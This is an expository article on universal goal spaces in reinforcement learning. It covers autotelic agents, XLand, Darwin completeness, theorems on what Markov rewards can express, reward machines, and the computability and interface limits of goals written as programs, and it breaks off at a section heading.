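# Universal goal spaces: goals written as programs or arbitrary reward functions, and what they leave to the designer

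## What is a universal goal space, and why would anyone want one?

A universal goal space is a set of goals for an artificial agent that contains every goal in some very large class, such as all those that a computer program could score. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Normally an engineer decides what earns the reward. Some researchers build agents that choose their own goals, but most of these agents choose from a range that an engineer has fixed. A universal goal space removes that limit. It is unclear how much this changes, because someone still has to design how the agent picks a goal from an unlimited number.

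### Agents that set their own goals

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and arrives in a new state s′. A reward function assigns a number, R(s, a, s′), to each step. The agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that makes its total reward large. Most systems give later rewards less weight, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a constant no greater than 1. Suppose a robot arm receives 1 for every step on which a block sits on a shelf, and 0 otherwise. If training succeeds, the arm puts the block on the shelf early and leaves it there.

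Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey systems that have no such reward function from outside. They call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it represents, chooses and pursues its own goals and judges whether it has reached them. The agent repeats a loop in which it observes its starting state, draws a goal, and acts with that goal as an extra input to its policy. It then stores a record of what happened, scores it with the goal's reward function, and adjusts its policy to score better next time. It can also rescore the record against other goals, which researchers call hindsight relabelling. If an arm aiming for the shelf drops the block on the floor, the record is a good example of how to put a block on the floor. In the more ambitious versions, the agent also revises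 how it describes goals, how it scores them and which ones it tends to draw.

In this framework, a goal is a pair g = (z, R), where the encoding z is a compact description that the policy takes as input and R is a reward function that measures progress. For a robot in a maze, z might be a pair of coordinates, and R might return 1 whenever the robot comes within a set distance of that point. For an agent that takes instructions in words, z might encode the sentence "grow any blue object", and R might be a classifier that checks whether a blue object has grown. So the set of goals open to an agent is essentially a set of reward functions.

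Colas and colleagues call a system "autotelic" if it draws its own goals, even if an engineer supplied the encodings, the list of valid goals and the scoring. Of the 27 systems they classify, 12 use encodings and reward functions supplied by the engineer, 9 learn only the encodings, and 6 learn both. Learning still leaves limits on the goals. Several systems train a model on states the agent has already visited and then draw goals from that model, which keeps the agent close to what it has already seen. One exception in the survey, IMAGINE, recombines parts of sentences it has learned into goals it has never encountered, although it can only use words it already has.

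In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) similarly describe how researchers commonly define a bounded space of reward functions and then sample from it. They see this as a limitation because an agent with a bounded set of tasks should eventually settle on the best behaviour for those tasks, whereas children keep finding new things to do.

### A very large bounded space

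A bounded goal space can still be large. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) groups the systems PowerPlay, POET and XLand in a line of work that aims to widen the range of problems an agent meets during learning. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) presents XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world built at DeepMind. XLand's goals are logical formulas over predicates, which are simple statements about the scene that are either true or false at any moment. Each predicate applies a relation such as "near", "on", "seeing" or "holding" to objects, players or floors. A goal joins predicates with "and" into options, and joins options with "or". For example, a goal might be "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it". The reward is 1 on every step at which the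 formula is true and 0 otherwise.

Stooke and colleagues calculate that players can have more than 10¹⁸ distinct goals when each goal has three options of three predicates, drawn from a set of about 200. Pairing these goals gives more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

"Touch the yellow pyramid, then pick up the purple sphere" cannot be written as an XLand goal, because the reward depends only on the current state. If two players stand in the same spot holding the same purple sphere, in otherwise identical scenes, any XLand formula gives them the same reward, even if only one of them touched the pyramid first. Colas and colleagues call goals of this kind time-extended and give "jump twice" as an example. An engineer can add a feature to the state, such as a marker that switches on when a player has touched the pyramid, but that works only for the histories the engineer thought of.

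The vocabulary also limits which goals can be expressed. XLand's simulation tracks the velocity of objects, but if "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding" are the only relations available, no formula can express the goal of making a sphere roll quickly. Combining the same predicates in more ways does not help with either problem.

### What "universal" means

Logic offers a simple case of a language that does leave nothing out. A truth function takes some inputs, each true or false, and returns true or false. The operation NAND ("not both") returns false when its two inputs are both true and returns true otherwise. The other familiar operations follow from it:

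- NOT A is A NAND A.
- A AND B is (A NAND B) NAND (A NAND B).
- A OR B is (A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B).

Any truth function can be written with AND, OR and NOT. AND and NOT can describe each combination of inputs for which the function returns true, and OR can join the descriptions. (A function that never returns true is A AND NOT A.) NAND can express all three operators, so it is enough on its own. AND and OR are not enough without NOT, because changing an input from false to true never turns a formula made only of AND and OR from true to false, whereas changing A from false to true does turn NOT A from true to false.

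A language is expressively complete, or universal, for a class of things if it has at least one expression for every member of the class. Calling a goal space universal therefore means little unless you also name the class. NAND, for example, is complete for truth functions but can't express that one number is twice another. Similarly, XLand's format is complete for the truth functions of its own predicates, provided that formulas may be as long as necessary, but it has no formula for the pyramid followed by the sphere.

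The most important class for goal spaces comes from computing. A programming language is Turing complete if it can express any computation that a computer could perform, given enough time and memory. Most general-purpose languages, including Python, are Turing complete. If a goal can be any Python program that takes a record of behaviour and returns a score, the goal space is complete for all computable scoring rules over that record. This doesn't settle whether a score can capture every aim worth having.

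*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) uses goals of this sort. Each one is a Python function that takes the state before a step, the action, the state after it and some extra information about the environment, and returns a number. The function can also keep a memory between steps, which the system wipes at the end of each episode. In XLand, such a function could handle the pyramid and the sphere in a few lines by setting a marker when the player touches the pyramid, and returning 1 if the marker is set and the player holds the sphere.

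The similar phrase "universal reward function" has a slightly different meaning. *OMNI* (2023) uses it for a function that can determine whether any task has been completed, and calls such a function essential for training an agent that can handle any task. It proposes having a language model invent each task and write the code that checks it. In *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes an agent for virtual worlds, Google's Gemini model sets the tasks and also produces a score from screen images and a goal stated in words. A universal goal space is a set of many reward functions, while a universal reward function is a single function that takes the goal as an input. The two are similar in practice, because giving that single function a particular goal yields one reward function, but it is universal only to the extent that its scores are accurate across goals.

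### Darwin completeness

The best-known argument for removing the limits concerns whole environments, which include goals. In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune thought assembling general intelligence by hand was still worthwhile, but argued that researchers should shift a substantial share of their investment to searching for an algorithm that produces it. Such an algorithm would need, among other things, a supply of environments to learn in. Clune and his colleagues had already built POET, which generates obstacle courses and trains simulated robots to cross them, keeping a new course if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots. POET describes each course with a short list of numbers for features such as the hilliness of the ground, the width of the gaps and the height of the tree stumps, so it cannot produce a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess.

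Clune wanted an encoding that could produce any possible learning environment, and he called such an encoding "Darwin complete", by analogy with "Turing complete". He proposed using a recurrent neural network, which has internal memory, to generate the environment. These networks are Turing complete, so in theory one could generate anything from a set of labelled images to a virtual world with sound and touch.

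His case for wanting this rests partly on the history of technology. Inventors rarely reach an ambitious target by aiming directly at it. The microwave oven, for example, grew out of radar, which no one trying to heat food faster would have started with. If nobody can predict the stepping stones, nobody can list the useful environments in advance, and a hand-designed range is likely to leave out something important. He also points to biological evolution, in which each new species creates ways for others to live, as gazelles provide food for cheetahs and cheetahs provide a habitat for microbes, without a designer listing the possibilities.

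The evolutionary example supports a rich space more clearly than an unlimited one, since everything on Earth evolved under the same fixed physics. Clune says that his networks may be too expressive to search, and that it might be better to confine the environments to a physics simulator. That would shrink the search and make the resulting skills more relevant to our world. He calls it a "wide open question" what the generator of environments should aim for. Later systems have moved towards Darwin completeness without reaching it. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), for example, writes environments in Python but still depends on one simulator.

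A universal goal space is more modest than a Darwin-complete encoding because only the reward function varies, while the world stays the same. Clune's worry about unforeseen stepping stones also applies to goals, as does his admission that being able to produce anything does not determine what to produce.

### Possible goals, likely goals and kept goals

Sigaud and colleagues doubt that anyone can define a space of reward functions that covers everything people do. They also ask how, given such a space, one should sample suitable tasks for an agent over its lifetime. To answer them, we need to separate some issues that the word "universal" tends to blur.

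The support of a goal distribution is the set of goals with a probability above zero of being drawn. The goal prior is the distribution from which the system draws goals before the agent has learned anything. Two goal priors with the same support can lead to very different agents, for example if one gives "stand near the purple sphere" a probability of a half and the other gives it one in a billion. The selection rule determines which proposed goals the system keeps, for instance those that are new or that the agent can learn.

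Suppose the system proposes a goal g with probability p(g), and the selection rule keeps g, once proposed, with probability k(g). Then g's share of the goals the agent ends up with is proportional to p(g) × k(g). Making the goal language universal can at most make p(g) positive for some goals where it was zero. It does not determine how large p(g) is for those goals, and it has no effect on k(g).

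All of this is visible in *Habitats*, because its parts are separate pieces of software. The goal language admits any valid Python reward function. A language model that Bolouri and colleagues call the Planner reviews the current population of goals and writes instructions for new ones, and another, the Mutator, turns the instructions into code. The system then trains a new policy on each new reward and applies a survival test. A goal survives only if the policy trained on it scores at least as high on it as every other policy in the population, and higher than random behaviour. Each policy gets a fixed amount of training, so the system will tend to discard a goal that takes longer to learn, even if the goal is interesting and the language permits it, and even though the Planner may have proposed it.

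The same experiments give some idea of how much it matters where proposals come from. Bolouri and colleagues compared the full system with one version that had no Planner and another that wrote each new reward from scratch, without looking at earlier ones. All three used the same goal language and survival test. By the end, the full system's policies were 1.8 times as diverse as those of the version without a Planner and 2.5 times as diverse as those of the version that started from scratch, averaged over four environments with three runs in each. Diversity here measures how differently the policies score across the rewards in their own population, so each version was judged partly by rewards it had generated itself, and three runs is not many. Still, changing only how goals were proposed made a sizeable difference. Stooke and colleagues found something similar in XLand, which has a bounded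 space. Adjusting the tasks to the agent's progress, rather than drawing them uniformly, was particularly important for learning.

One of two rival views of universality is that it frees the agent. On this view, the engineer's list of goals was the constraint, and removing it means that no goal is ruled out in advance. This fits the way Sigaud and colleagues equate autonomy with the ability to set one's own goals and learn to achieve them from one's own signals. It also fits the complaint in Colas and colleagues that a goal space fixed beforehand is not enough for the problem they want to solve.

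On the other view, universality only moves the designer's influence, because someone still has to choose a goal prior and a selection rule, or the process that produces them. Those choices shape what the agent does as surely as a list of goals would. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which lets a language-model agent generate its own tasks, leans this way. It denies that absolute open-endedness exists, and aims for agents whose implementation is bounded but whose behaviour looks unbounded, so that they appear to choose their own goals. Both views are compatible with a universal language enlarging the support, but they differ over whether a goal prior and a selection rule constrain an agent as a list does.

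## What can reward functions and programs express?

A richer language adds goals that an agent could sample, but how much it adds depends on what its goals can refer to. Goal languages can be roughly ordered by how much of the agent's behaviour can affect the score. Each row of the table below gives a language and a goal that it can state but the language in the row above cannot.

| Goal language | What the score depends on | A goal it can state |
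|---|---|---|
| Target states | Whether the agent is in one of a chosen set of states | Reach the flag |
| Markov reward functions | The current state, the action and the next state | Reach the flag, but stand still rather than walk into the fire |
| Reward machines and temporal logic | The current step and a fixed, finite memory of earlier events | Touch the yellow pyramid, then pick up the purple sphere |
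| Programs over the whole history | Anything a computer can work out from the record | Put down exactly as many spheres as you picked up, however many that is |

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) discusses a small grid world that contains a flag and a fire. If the goal is only to reach the flag, an agent that walks into the fire and an agent that never moves fail equally. A Markov reward function, which depends only on the current step, can distinguish them by assigning 1 at the flag, −1 in the fire and 0 elsewhere.

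In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. If a Markov reward function could always supply that signal, the space of all Markov reward functions would contain every goal.

### Three ways to define a task

To test this, Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. Bob's environment has finitely many states and actions, a fixed starting state and a fixed discount γ. His policies are deterministic, so he always takes the same action in the same state. Alice's task can take one of three forms:

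- A set of acceptable policies. Alice divides all the policies into good ones and bad ones.
- An ordering of policies. Alice ranks some policies above others, and may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories. Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of a given length. This lets her say, for example, that Bob should reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reach a halfway point within twenty.

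A reward function realises a task if the totals it produces match Alice's wishes exactly. For a policy π, this total is its value V(π), the expected discounted sum of rewards from the starting state. To realise a set of acceptable policies, a reward function must give all of them the same value and every other policy a lower one. To realise an ordering, it must put the values of the policies, or the totals along the trajectories, in Alice's order.

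Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three forms, some environment has a task that no Markov reward function realises. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the result for acceptable policies as if it held in every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest realises any set of acceptable policies Alice chooses.

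### Two states and two actions

The smallest failures need only two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Suppose that either action always takes Bob to the other state. He has four policies, π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁ and π₂₂, where the first digit is his action in s₀ and the second is his action in s₁. Write r₀(i) for the reward for action i in s₀, and r₁(j) for the reward for action j in s₁. Bob starts in s₀ and alternates, so with γ between 0 and 1:

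V(πᵢⱼ) = r₀(i) + γr₁(j) + γ²r₀(i) + γ³r₁(j) + … = [r₀(i) + γr₁(j)] / (1 − γ²)

Suppose Alice accepts every policy except always taking a₂. Then π₁₁, π₁₂ and π₂₁ must all be optimal, so their values must be equal. π₁₁ and π₂₁ differ only in s₀, so they can tie only if r₀(1) = r₀(2). Similarly, π₁₁ and π₁₂ differ only in s₁, so they can tie only if r₁(1) = r₁(2). Both actions then earn the same reward in every state, so π₂₂ is optimal too.

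Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker "range" criterion, which lets the good policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every bad policy and is within some fixed amount of the best. The example fails the stricter criterion but can meet this one. If a₁ always gives a reward of 1, a₂ always gives 0 and γ is 0.9, the values are 10 for π₁₁, about 5.3 for π₁₂, about 4.7 for π₂₁ and 0 for π₂₂.

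The weaker criterion does not help if Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state, so that only π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable. From the formula above, V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂) = V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁), because each side contains all four rewards once. If both acceptable policies had higher values than the other two, the right side would be larger than the left, so no reward function can express the task. Abel and colleagues show that changing the transitions or discount does not make it expressible either.

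The reason is that an agent with a Markov reward can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the policy's value. If the starting policy is acceptable, every policy along the way must be too. To get from π₁₂ to π₂₁, Bob has to pass through π₁₁ or π₂₂, which Alice rejects. "Always move in the same direction" fails in a grid for the same reason. Going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both acceptable, but policies that go north in some states and east in others are not.

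These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were impossible to express with a reward function, and the share that reward functions could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so Alice's requirements are linear equations and inequalities. An efficient algorithm can therefore find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists.

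If Alice only wants one particular deterministic policy to be optimal, she can always write a reward function that makes it so, by giving Bob 1 whenever he does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accept this but say that it makes the question "rather trivial". In a complex environment, learning rarely finds the best policy, so a reward function also has to rank the flawed policies that learning does find. Alice would also have to know the right policy before she could write this reward, which would leave Bob little to work out.

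### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate look at three kinds of task that people might want. The first involves several objectives at once, such as a taxi's safety, punctuality and energy use. They prove that a single Markov reward function can reproduce the desired ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. Outside a few degenerate cases, this excludes giving safety strict priority, maximising the lowest-scoring objective, and maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold. For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a point for safety and a point for punctuality. If it aims to maximise the lower of the two totals, its best choice depends on which total is lower so far, but a Markov reward function doesn't take past points into account.

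Attitudes to risk are also hard to express. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth more on average. Economists describe this caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as the amount grows. Skalse and Abate show that one cannot generally do the same to a Markov reward function. If γ is at least 0.5 and two such functions rank all conceivable trajectories alike, their totals satisfy G₁ = bG₂ + a, for some constant a and positive constant b. Shifting and stretching the totals leaves every choice between gambles unchanged, so it cannot make the agent more cautious. There can be exceptions when only the trajectories possible in a particular environment count, for instance if the agent can never return to a state it has left, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail.

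The remaining kind, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what the agent could do. "Always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a way back, whether or not it uses it. In any one environment, an engineer can find the states with no way back and penalise them. However, no single reward function works in every environment, unless the task depends on the environment only superficially. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation because the point of reinforcement learning is to handle environments the engineer does not already understand.

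### When the reward hypothesis is true

These counterexamples do not establish which goals reward can express. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give a complete answer in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, given a particular reading of "goal". They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. One policy is better than another if, from some point in time onwards, the histories it produces are always preferable. They also let the discount vary from step to step. A Markov reward function can then represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

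- Completeness: for any two distributions, the preferences favour one or are indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
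- Temporal γ-indifference: placing the same step t in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and guarantee that a utility function u can score whole histories. The fifth axiom is new, and lets us split that score into rewards for single steps. If h is a history and t·h is the same history with step t placed before it, then u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

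The pyramid and sphere example violates the fifth axiom. Without touching the pyramid, picking up the sphere is worth no more than doing nothing, so the preference between them has zero strength. The axiom requires the strength after touching the pyramid to be γ(t) times that, which is also zero, but touching the pyramid first makes picking up the sphere better than doing nothing. Bowling and colleagues show that Alice's demand for each action in exactly one state breaks the same axiom.

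They also point out that the four older axioms are enough, without the fifth, if rewards may depend on history. The reward for step t after history h can be the resulting change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), and these changes add up to the utility of the whole history.

The other axioms exclude some sensible goals too. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi must earn as many points for speed as it can while keeping its average energy use at or below 1 unit. Plan A uses 1 unit and earns 5 points. Plan B uses 2 units and earns 10 points, but breaks the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the taxi carries out its plan or stays parked, using no energy and earning no points. The preference reverses, because plan B now averages 1 unit and 5 points, which is within the limit and better than plan A's average of 2.5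 points.

Giving up the continuity axiom has milder consequences. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that no gain justifies any chance of it. No single number can represent this preference. If two safe outcomes are worth 1 and 2 and the disaster is worth −1,000,000, a one-in-ten-million risk of disaster lowers the expected value by only about 0.1, so the agent will accept that risk to move from 1 to 2. With a larger penalty, it would still accept a small enough risk. The paper shows that preferences satisfying the remaining axioms can still be represented by a reward function, but the function may have to return several numbers in order of priority, where each number matters only if the earlier ones tie. Representing a single disastrous outcome of this sort takes two numbers.

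Completeness is perhaps the most philosophically contentious axiom. Someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy and still not be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises, without overturning the theorem, that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must rule out goals with incomparable parts. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem and uses its axioms to argue that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different sense from maximising reward.

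### Goals with a memory

A reward machine is a simple way to let rewards depend on history. It has a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them when certain events happen, and a rule for what reward to give. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of delivering mail to an office. The machine starts in an internal state that gives no reward. When the agent collects the mail, the machine moves to a second state, where reaching the office can earn a reward. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) describes a longer machine for patrolling rooms A, B, C and D in order. A machine with one internal state uses the same reward rule throughout, so Markov reward functions are a special case.

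Temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, can state many of the same goals. The goal of touching the pyramid and then picking up the sphere becomes "eventually (touch the pyramid, and after that eventually pick up the sphere)". A reward machine for this goal needs one internal state for before the agent touches the pyramid and another for after.

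Memory also solves Alice's problem with the two states. Suppose the machine stores Bob's last action and gives a reward of 1 whenever his next action is different. The policies π₁₂ and π₂₁ then earn 1 on every step after the first, while π₁₁ and π₂₂ earn nothing.

A reward machine cannot count without limit. Suppose the goal is for the agent to put down as many spheres as it picked up, and the machine has ten internal states. If the agent can pick up between 0 and 10 spheres, there are eleven possible counts, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. The machine will then treat those counts alike, whatever the agent puts down. Reward machines are therefore limited to regular languages, the patterns that a finite memory can recognise.

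Several recent systems can express more reward functions by adding memory that can grow. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a list that the machine can change only at one end. The machine can handle the counting goal by adding an item for each sphere picked up and removing one for each sphere put down. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, get similar abilities from a language originally meant for checking whether running software behaves as it should. Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, use counters and prove that their machines can model any reward function that a formal language can describe. A finite machine with just two unlimited counters can carry out any computation.

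At the most expressive level, a goal can be any program over the whole history. The Python goals of Bolouri and colleagues come close to this level within a single episode. Abel and Ho likewise rank reward programs, including the game language of Davidson and colleagues, as more expressive than Markov reward.

### What memory costs

Markov rewards are popular largely because they make learning easier. If the past does not affect future rewards, an agent needs only one estimate of future reward for each action in each state, and it can improve that estimate every time it returns to the state. If the whole history matters, the agent may learn much less from returning. With two actions and twenty steps, each of more than a million possible action sequences might have its own score. Abel and colleagues doubt that such general rewards are a reasonable target for learning, and Bowling and colleagues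 add that a limited agent may be unable to compute them, because that can require remembering the entire past.

Reward machines keep most of this difficulty under control. If the agent sees both the machine's internal state and the environment's state, the combined problem is Markov again. A grid with 100 positions and a machine with two internal states give 200 combinations. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) also show the agent the machine itself. The agent can then split a task into stages, or work out what reward each step would have earned if the machine had been in a different internal state. An agent that picks up the sphere before touching the pyramid can still use that experience to learn how to pick it up afterwards, much as an agent can with hindsight relabelling. In their experiments, agents that were shown this structure learned faster and reached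 better policies.

Greater expressive power need not make every goal harder to learn. Bester and colleagues report that their counting machines needed less experience than competing methods. An arbitrary Python function does not guarantee this benefit. Its memory may grow with the record, and if the agent cannot see that memory, two situations that look identical to it may give different rewards.

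Two programs can also mean the same thing but differ in how easy they are to learn from. Abel and Ho treat the rewards as the syntax of a goal and the resulting preferences between policies as its meaning. For example, a runner whose goal is a fast marathon might add a small reward for beating yesterday's time. Without a matching penalty for getting slower, the runner earns the most reward by endlessly alternating between slower and faster times, so the added reward changes the goal. With the right penalty, the best behaviour is the same as it was before the addition, and the runner gets useful feedback sooner. A universal language contains many versions of each goal, and a system that discards goals the agent fails to learn in time may keep one version and discard another.

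### Goals that no scoring program captures

Some scoring rules are not computable. All finite histories can be numbered, and so can all programs that give every history a score of 0 or 1. We can then define a goal that gives history n the opposite of the score that program n gives it. No program computes this goal, because each program n is wrong about history n. It is hard to see why anyone would want this goal, but some natural questions, such as whether a given program will ever stop, are also uncomputable.

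A more practical limitation is that reinforcement learning averages scores over possible outcomes. Suppose a robot has one parcel to give to either Ann or Ben, and its goal is to make the smaller of their two chances of getting it as large as possible. The best policy is to toss a coin, because always choosing the same person leaves the other with no chance. But a program that scores histories can base its score only on who received the parcel. The expected score of the coin toss is the average of the scores for the two outcomes, so always choosing one of the two people will score at least as well. A richer programming language would not help, because the goal concerns the probabilities of histories rather than any one history.

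Modal goals remain difficult for a similar reason. Suppose an agent walks through a door that closes behind it. The door can open again in one environment but not in another, and the agent's record so far is the same in both. A program that reads only the record must score the two cases the same, even though the agent can go back in only one of them. To distinguish them, the program would need facts about the environment that the record leaves out.

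Goals with strict priorities or incomparable parts do not reduce to one number. A program could return a list of numbers instead, but the agent would then need a rule for comparing lists, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not supply.

"Any reward function" and "any goal" are therefore different claims. If "reward function" has its usual Markov meaning, a space of all reward functions cannot express "the pyramid and then the sphere". If it means any program that scores the record, the space includes that goal, but it still cannot express the goal of the robot that gives Ann and Ben an equal chance.

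## Which limits remain when the goal language has none?

A language can express goals that the agent has no way to pursue. Suppose a household robot has wheels, an arm and a camera but no thermometer, and its goal is to make the room warmer. In Python the goal takes one line, which compares the temperature at the end of the record with that at the start. The line is useful only if the program can read the temperature and returns a score, and if the robot can change the temperature and can learn how. These four conditions apply to every goal language, including universal ones.

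### Reading the relevant facts

A goal program can use only the variables that its interface supplies. *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) makes this rule explicit. A language model writes reward programs for a humanoid robot that moves boxes around. Each program divides a task into stages, with a reward for each stage and a test for moving on to the next. The code can use ordinary Python arithmetic, but it can read only variables on a declared list, such as the object's height, its velocity and its distance from the target. Before the robot tries a program, a validator discards it if it reads any variable not on the list.

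Some gaps in an interface are harder to notice. Xu and colleagues' rewards use states that record geometry but not contact force. If a gentle grip and a crushing one involve the same positions and speeds, any reward computed from those states will give them the same score.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) describes an interface of this kind with a labelling function L, which turns each state and action into features. The goal scores the sequence L(s₀, a₀), L(s₁, a₁), and so on. If two histories produce the same features at every step, every goal program gives them the same score. So even a universal language, which can express every computable rule about those features, cannot express a rule that depends on anything else.

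The robot's designer could use a stand-in for temperature, such as whether the heater's light is on. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, warn that if the available variables miss something important, a reward can be precise as code and still be misaligned with what the designer wanted. For example, the light may be on while the window is open. A more careful program could also check the window and how long the heater has been running, but its score would still be an estimate that depends on assumptions about the room. In a simulator this problem may never come up, because the program can read the temperature directly. Zhang and colleagues note that the variables a reward needs in the physical world are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable.

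### Returning a verdict

Now suppose the robot gets a thermometer, and its designer wants the room to stay warm. The goal program takes the record, simulates the room forward until the temperature settles, and compares the final temperature with the starting one. If the simulated heater has a thermostat, the temperature may go up and down forever, in which case the program never returns a score. Any goal program written in a general-purpose language can start running, but there is no guarantee that it will return anything.

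Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine in advance, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or loop forever. This is known as the halting problem. If such a checker existed, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

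Henry Rice generalised the result in 1951. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code looks. Unless every program has the property or none does, no general test can determine which programs have it. A computer can easily check whether a goal program contains the word "temperature", but two more useful properties are beyond any general test:

- A goal is satisfiable if at least one possible record would earn a score of 1.
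- A goal is trivial if every record earns the same score.

Any program p can be made part of this goal: "Run p. When it stops, return 1 if the room got warmer and 0 otherwise." If p stops, this is the goal of warming the room, which is satisfiable. If p never stops, no record ever earns a score, so the goal is unsatisfiable. A general test for satisfiable goals could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed no general method can do. The same argument works for triviality if the last step is simply "return 1".

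Even if the goal language keeps only programs that always finish, no general test can decide whether a goal is satisfiable or whether it is trivial. One such program is the goal "on a record of n steps, run p for n steps, and return 1 if it has stopped by then and 0 otherwise", which always finishes even if p does not. If p eventually stops, a long enough record scores 1, so the goal is satisfiable. If p never stops, every record scores 0, so the goal is trivial. A general test for either property would again solve the halting problem.

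These proofs assume that records can be arbitrarily long. If episodes have a maximum length, each step has finitely many possible outcomes, and a goal program always finishes, a computer could in principle run the program on every record. But with ten possible outcomes at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ records to try.

The theorems also leave room for tests that work on many programs but not all. A search can confirm that a goal is satisfiable by finding a record that earns 1. If the search keeps failing, though, we may never know whether the goal is impossible or the search has not gone on long enough. *Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) includes an example among its 397 problems, each of which is a short Python function that the solver must make return True. The problem concerns a process that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds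 1. Mathematicians believe that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, and the puzzle asks for a cycle that would prove them wrong. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but nobody knows whether one exists.

### Time limits, restricted languages and samples

Designers usually deal with endless loops by setting a time limit. Schuster and colleagues count an answer as valid only if the function returns True within a specified time. They need the limit because running a proposed answer can start an infinite loop, as can happen with their puzzle that asks for code whose value is its own text. With a time limit, a computer could settle whether a puzzle has an answer by trying every answer short enough to read in time. But this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases.

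A time limit changes the goal from "the program returns 1" to "the program returns 1 in time". If the robot's program needs a minute to simulate the room overnight and the limit is ten seconds, every record fails, even when the robot did everything right. This restriction is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the goal language. If the limit is in seconds, a faster computer adds goals to the usable space without changing the language.

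Limits on episode length have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues run each episode for 700 steps at 50 steps per second, and the resulting 14 seconds is long enough to push a box to a mark but not to warm a room.

Another approach is to restrict the language so that every program finishes. Reward machines, for instance, make one move per step of the record, and a computer can check whether a machine could ever give a reward by tracing the routes between its internal states. This restriction also means that reward machines cannot count without limit, as the goal of matching the number of spheres showed.

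However cleverly a language is restricted, it leaves out some computable goals if every program in it finishes and a computer can list them all. The numbering trick that earlier gave an uncomputable goal here gives a computable one that the language lacks. This goal scores history n one higher than program n does, and a computer can calculate the score by running program n and adding 1. A language that can express all computable scoring rules must therefore also contain programs that never finish.

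Designers can also run a goal program on a sample of records and discard it if it crashes, takes too long or always returns the same score. This test tends to remove goals that reward rare events. If a fraction q of records earn a reward, a sample of n independent records misses all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A goal that one record in 10,000 satisfies therefore has about a 90% chance of being discarded when tested on 1,000 records. PowerPlay requires stronger evidence and accepts a new task only after showing, within a time limit, that the agent can solve it.

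Schuster and colleagues test samples for the opposite fault, puzzles that are too easy, by trying small integers and common strings. They leave out image classification and common-sense questions because a program cannot easily verify the answers, and they also exclude interactive tasks.

### Bringing the goal about

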